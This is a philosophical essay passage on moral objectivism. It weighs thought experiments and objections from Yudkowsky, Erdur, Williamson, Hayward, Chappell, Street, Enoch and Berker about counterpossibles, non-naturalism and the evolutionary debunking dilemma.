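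Yudkowsky thinks that most people would drag a child off a railway track even if nothing justified it, so their concern for the child doesn't seem to depend on moral facts. He worries that belief in such facts could even make them stop caring. In 1966, the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin gave 1,066 schoolchildren the Biblical story in which Joshua's army kills everyone in Jericho. Of these children, 66% approved of what Joshua did and 26% totally disapproved. When another 168 children read the same story about a "General Lin" in ancient China, 7% approved and 75% totally disapproved.

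These results count against deference to God or to one's own people (Joshua belonged to the children's own people), but hardly against objectivism. Objectivists deny that a massacre becomes right because of who ordered it. They can treat the tablet the same way, because an inscription is just another assertion, and Socrates' question about the gods applies to it too. If pain isn't already good, writing "Pain Is Good" on a stone won't make it good, wherever the stone is.

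Suppose instead that the tablet accurately reports the moral facts. Then asking whether we should follow it is asking whether we should do what we really should do, and the answer is trivially yes. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post accepts this and would conclude that the intuition against pain was mistaken, but points out that a psychopath could also write a tablet to suit himself. This position is consistent, but few people could sincerely say it about infants. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) raises the related doubt that knowledge of normative facts may not even be necessary for deciding what to do. If it isn't, it is unclear who should care whether realism about those facts is true.

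### Why is it wrong?

In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, the philosopher Melis Erdur reaches a similar objection by repeatedly asking why. Suppose a killing was permissible because it was self-defence. Why does self-defence matter? A utilitarian may answer that such killings lead to less pain, and a Kantian that everyone could act on the killer's principle. We can then ask why pain or universal principles matter. Erdur thinks that people who base morality on our judgements must eventually answer "because we judge that they do", and that objectivists must answer "because an independent reality dictates it".

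She agrees with objectivists that our disapproval is the wrong kind of thing to make genocide wrong, but she thinks the same of the dictate of an independent reality. In her view, genocide is wrong because of the suffering and loss, whether or not anything beyond them confirms that suffering is bad. She therefore rejects both views, and in a later article, *Both moral realism and relativism are wrong*, she argues that we should do without such metaphysical stories and stand firm in our own convictions.

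Objectivists can reply that caring about the infant and recognising the wrong don't compete. Chappell, who criticised Street's defence of indifference to Tuesdays, gives this reply in *Normative vs Metaethical (constitutive) Wrong-making* (2015). Someone who asks why it is wrong to cause gratuitous pain may want to know which features make the act wrong, and the answer is the pain. They may instead want to know what wrongness consists in. Chappell is a non-naturalist, an objectivist who thinks moral facts can't be reduced to natural ones, so his answer to the second question is only that wrongness is wrongness. Similarly, if someone asks why the soup is hot, we can mention the stove or the motion of the molecules, and neither answer makes the other less important.

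Blanchard (2019), in *Melis Erdur's Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, makes the same point with physics. Newton explains that an object has stayed at rest because no force has acted on it, and he supports this with the law of inertia. If someone asks why that law makes a difference and he answers "because an independent reality dictates that it does", he is only saying that he takes the law to be real and not just a useful construction, which adds nothing to the physics. Blanchard thinks objectivists make the same kind of remark when they mention an independent moral reality, and so aren't giving a further reason against genocide that could make the victims a secondary concern.

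The comparison with physics also helps with the tablet. We can suppose that the laws of motion had been different and physicists had had to make different predictions. Nobody concludes from this that physics has no authority, or that physicists should write down whichever laws they prefer. So our being able to suppose that a truth were otherwise does not by itself discredit it.

This seems a good answer to Erdur, because her argument requires the independent reality to be a rival to the suffering, and objectivists don't have to treat it as one. But the comparison with physics fails in one respect, because we admire physicists for being ready to change their minds about inertia if the evidence changes, and it is much less clear that we should admire the same readiness about whether torturing infants is wrong.

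### Counterpossibles

Objectivists can also reject the supposition. They usually hold that basic moral truths are necessary, so an act that is wrong here would be wrong in any possible world where it caused the same agony for the same reasons. On this view, the moral facts could not have favoured torture, just as two and two could not have made five. "If the moral facts favoured torture, we ought to torture" is then a *counterpossible*, a counterfactual whose "if" clause could not be true.

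Philosophers disagree about which counterpossibles are true. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends the orthodox view that they all are. The argument for it is short:

1. Whether "if A were so, B would be so" is true depends on the possible worlds where A is true, and on which of those are worlds where B is true as well.
2. If A is impossible, there are no worlds where A is true, and so none where A and B are both true.
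3. Changing B makes no difference to this, so all counterpossibles are true or all are false.
4. "If A were so, A would be so" is true even when A is impossible.
5. So all counterpossibles are true.

It follows both that if the moral facts favoured torture, we ought to torture, and that if they favoured torture, we ought not to. An objectivist can accept both claims and still protect infants.

Objectivists can dismiss the reversed test as trivial only if every counterpossible (a conditional whose antecedent is impossible) is true. Williamson discusses an example based on the philosopher Daniel Nolan's work: if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the South American mountains would have cared. Nobody can square the circle, so the orthodox view counts this sentence as true, but it seems plainly false. Critics of that view therefore add impossible worlds to the possible ones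 and let some counterpossibles be false. Williamson answers that we judge conditionals by a rule of thumb that is usually reliable but goes wrong here.

Erdur gives a better reason for not dismissing the universal-approval case. Suppose someone claims that genocide is wrong ultimately because two plus two equals four. We might object, "So if two plus two weren't four, genocide would be fine?" The supposition is impossible, but the objection makes sense because it is a way of asking what arithmetic has to do with genocide. She thinks we use the universal-approval case in the same way, to ask whether our disapproval is what makes genocide wrong in the actual world.

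Does the necessity reply also weaken the original test? It doesn't do so directly, because human beings could all have approved of torture. But objectivists often use suppositions that may not be possible:

| Supposition | Is it possible? | View that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every human being approves of torture | Yes | Relativism |
| God commands torture | No, if God is necessarily good | Divine command theory |
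| An ideal observer approves of torture | Perhaps not | Ideal observer theory |
| The moral facts favour torture | No, if basic moral truths are necessary | Objectivism |

An objectivist who rejects the bottom row just because the supposition is impossible should be equally willing to reject the question about God. It is fairer to keep both and treat them as questions about relevance. The objectivist can then answer Erdur's question directly, by saying that the agony is what makes the torture wrong.

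Necessity also affects the original test. Williamson notes that, on the usual logic, nothing possible counterfactually implies something impossible. Universal approval is possible, so if permissible torture is impossible, universal approval would not make torture permissible. An objectivist can therefore prove the verdict on W, the world where everyone approves. But someone who reaches the verdict this way can't then offer it as evidence for objectivism.

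### If there turn out to be no such facts

The necessity reply is about how things could have been, but we can also ask how they may turn out to be. If an unproved conjecture in arithmetic is true, it is necessarily true, yet a mathematician can sensibly wonder whether it is false. Objectivists can likewise wonder whether there are any stance-independent moral facts.

Hayward (2019), in *Immoral realism*, builds a moral objection on this possibility. His main target is non-naturalism, and his own example is a partner in pain. Applied to the infant, the argument is roughly this:

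1. According to non-naturalists, nothing matters unless there are non-natural moral facts.
2. These facts don't depend on what anyone thinks, so we could be wrong about whether there are any.
3. They cause nothing, so the infant would suffer in exactly the same way without them.
4. So non-naturalists must accept that if there are no such facts, the infant's agony doesn't matter.
5. It is morally wrong to accept this.

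Hayward supports line 5 by pointing out that we judge people partly by what would change their minds. Someone who discovers that their partner has been cheating for five years may reasonably feel they owe the partner less. Someone who would feel the same if their partner gained weight is a brute, even if the partner never gains any. Hayward also mentions a baseball fan who sincerely believes that nothing matters if the Mets lose, and Ivan in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who thinks everything is permitted if God is dead. He thinks Parfit made the same mistake by claiming that nothing would matter if there were only natural facts. Error theorists also accept that conditional, and differ from Parfit only about whether there are non-natural facts.

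Matthew Bedke turns a similar thought into a dilemma. Suppose non-naturalists learned that the non-natural properties were distributed differently than they had expected. Changing their moral views to fit would be immoral, like deciding that someone's pain doesn't matter because "the winds on Mars are swirling in one way rather than another". Ignoring the discovery would be irrational, since they believe their moral views are about those properties.

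Hayward thinks appealing to necessity doesn't help here, because we can judge people by their attitudes even to impossible situations. Hayward says Doctor Who is impossible because he changes the past, but being prepared to torture him would still be wicked. Besides, even if moral facts are necessary if they exist, that doesn't show that they exist. Rational people have given up non-naturalism, and non-naturalists should have a decent plan for what to do if they give it up too.

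A non-naturalist might object that the conditional is trivial. If the fact that agony matters just is a non-natural fact, line 4 amounts to "if agony doesn't matter, agony doesn't matter". Hayward, following the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta, replies that the non-naturalist can't simply assume this identity. We can't call a liquid water if it boils at 356.73°C, as mercury does, because we already know how water behaves. We also already know what bears on whether to comfort someone in pain, and a preference for simpler theories doesn't, though it does bear on whether there are non-natural facts.

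The most natural reply is to give up the theory, as Chappell suggests in *Ambiguously Normative Testimony* (2019), a response to Bedke. He imagines a reliable Oracle who reports that no non-natural property matches our beliefs about what is bad, and says he would sooner abandon non-naturalism than believe that torturing animals is okay. A zoologist who thinks all mammals have spines must accept that if her cat has no spine, it isn't a mammal. But if an infallible source told her the cat had no spine, she would give up the generalisation and still call the cat a mammal. Non-naturalists can treat Parfit's conditional the same way.

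Hayward anticipates this answer. He says he is criticising what the theory implies, not how its believers would behave, and he asks what moral grounds a non-naturalist could have for keeping morality in a world without non-natural facts. But someone who has given up the theory has also given up its claim that nothing would be wrong without such facts. Their grounds for opposing torture are still what it does to the infant. Hayward also asks why anyone should believe in non-natural facts if morality could survive without them. That is a fair question, but it is about whether the theory is necessary, and his original charge was that it is immoral.

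The reply works less well for moral beliefs we hold less firmly. Chappell does not accept prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. If the Oracle reported a non-natural property that fitted prioritarianism slightly better than his own view, he would change his mind. He sees nothing objectionable in this, because he would take the Oracle to be talking about badness, and anyone might learn about badness indirectly. This seems right, though it means that metaphysical evidence can change some of his moral views.

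The objection is less of a problem for other objectivists. If wrongness is a natural property related to suffering, opposition to torture depends on whether the infant suffers, as it should. In *Is There a Good Moral Argument Against Moral Realism?*, Golub (2021) argues that the objection also fails against minimal realism, which treats realism's own claims as part of moral discourse.

### Street's evolutionary dilemma

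The second cost comes from the verdict on W. If all human beings could be wrong about torture, then agreement and sincerity don't protect anyone from moral error, and objectivists must explain why we are not in error now. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution makes this very hard for them:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what human beings value. Parents who cared about their infants, for example, tended to leave more descendants.
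2. According to objectivists, moral truth doesn't depend on what human beings value.
3. Either selection pushed our values towards this independent truth, or it pushed them away from it or in directions unrelated to it.
4. If it did not push them towards the truth, any agreement between the two is a coincidence, and we are probably mistaken about a great deal.
5. If it did, the obvious explanation is that our ancestors survived better by recognising moral truths. This is poor science. Parental care spread because it kept children alive, and it would have done so whether or not it was morally good.
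6. So objectivists must accept either poor science or a coincidence.

Street avoids the problem because she thinks moral truth depends on our values. If selection had given us other values, other things would have been valuable for us, so she has no coincidence to explain.

According to Blackburn's *Sharon Street on The Independent Normative Truth as such*, Street holds that the same argument doesn't discredit our eyesight. Creatures that noticed logs and rocks did better because there really were logs and rocks to bump into, whereas creatures that valued survival would have done better even if survival had no value.

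### Two objectivist replies

Enoch tries to explain why our values roughly match the moral truth without supposing that selection tracked that truth. As Lenman (2014) describes the reply in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, selection "aims", metaphorically, at something like survival, and survival, or something that reliably promotes it, happens to be good. Selection therefore gave us roughly correct values, although the values and the truth had no effect on each other. Enoch calls this a pre-established harmony without God, and he concedes that a small miracle remains, since evolution might have aimed at something that wasn't good.

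Lenman finds the story incredible and the argument circular. Enoch supports the claim that survival is good by saying it is hard to deny. But creatures shaped by selection would find it hard to deny even if it were false, and Street has questioned the reliability of just such intuitions.

The charge of circularity is fair if Enoch wants to prove to a sceptic that our intuitions are reliable. He does something more modest by showing how objectivism and evolution could both be true. He also replaces many coincidences, one for each correct moral belief, with a single coincidence about survival. That is progress, but it leaves some important moral beliefs unexplained. Selection probably favoured people who cared far more about their own infants than about a rival group's, yet most of us think torturing either is equally wrong.

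Some objectivists reply that natural selection gave us a general ability to reason because it was useful for many tasks, and that we can apply it to subjects that never helped our ancestors survive, such as very large prime numbers. They argue that we can also use it to ask what difference between two infants could justify torturing one of them, and find none. Street answers that reasoning about values has to start from values we already have. If these are badly mistaken, making them more coherent won't bring them closer to the truth.

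Her answer is strong if moral reasoning only makes our values consistent. Intuitionists such as Huemer think it does more, and that we can see just by reflecting that agony is bad. If they are right, natural selection need not have supplied all our starting points. But they then have to defend this kind of insight, which they can't do without relying on it.

### Berker's criticism of Street

In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* (2014), Berker argues that Street conflates an argument that depends on evolution with an older problem that doesn't.

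Berker says that objectivists can fairly easily meet the evolutionary argument by distinguishing causation from grounding. Street uses grounding to explain why her own view involves no coincidence. On her view, selection *caused* our values, and moral facts hold *in virtue of* those values. Objectivists can likewise say, for instance, that an act is wrong in virtue of the agony it causes, and that selection caused us to care about agony. Our attitudes and the moral facts are then connected through agony, although neither produces the other.

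The older problem is how to justify trusting our most basic ways of forming beliefs without relying on them. Berker considers it one of the hardest in philosophy, but he argues that evolution adds little to it and that rejecting objectivism doesn't solve it. Street faces it too. She believes that what we have reason to do depends on our values, and she treats this as a truth about reasons. She therefore needs a way of knowing such truths, and natural selection has influenced her judgements as much as anyone's.

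He also shows how much Street has to deny to avoid objectivism. Suppose a utilitarian thinks an act is wrong because it frustrates people's preferences. Preferences are attitudes, so on a simple definition this utilitarian already makes moral facts depend on attitudes, and Street's argument doesn't apply. Street can avoid this result by asking what makes it true that preferences matter. But then her own view requires this truth to depend on attitudes, and the truth about *that* dependence to depend on attitudes too, and so on without end. Berker doubts that anyone else who believes in reasons has defended so strong a view. Even Lewis, whom Street counts as an ally, would not qualify as a defender of it.

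Blackburn also argues that Street's challenge applies too widely, but he thinks she is right about the view that there are irreducible moral facts outside the causal order. If that view is true, then for all we know our moral feelings may have nothing to do with the moral facts. Berker's distinction makes this less worrying than Blackburn suggests, because natural facts such as agony can connect our feelings to the moral facts. But this reply relies on the claim that agony makes acts wrong, and a sceptic will ask how we know that.

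### Comparing the costs

Agent relativists must call the torture in W permissible, and nihilists must deny that torture is wrong even here. Objectivists don't have to give any comparable verdict on a possible act in the reversed test. At most, they have to accept a repugnant conditional, and they can say that its "if" clause is impossible or that they would abandon their theory before acting on it. This is a real problem for non-naturalists, but a much smaller one than agent relativists or nihilists face.

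Street's dilemma is a larger problem of a different kind. Objectivists can give the verdicts that most people want, but they have trouble explaining how they know these verdicts are correct. This matters because their case against nihilism depends on our being more certain that torture is wrong than that the nihilist's premises are true. If objectivism implied that we couldn't know torture is wrong, the same reasoning would count against objectivism. Someone certain that they *know* torture is wrong could conclude that its wrongness must depend on attitudes.

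Enoch and Berker give objectivists enough to resist that conclusion by showing how our attitudes could match independent moral facts even if selection didn't track those facts. But their arguments show that the match exists only if we assume some moral truths. Nihilists have no match to explain, because they don't believe in any moral truths. The match is easier to explain if moral truth depends on our attitudes, but people who hold this view must still rely on their own judgement when they claim that it does.
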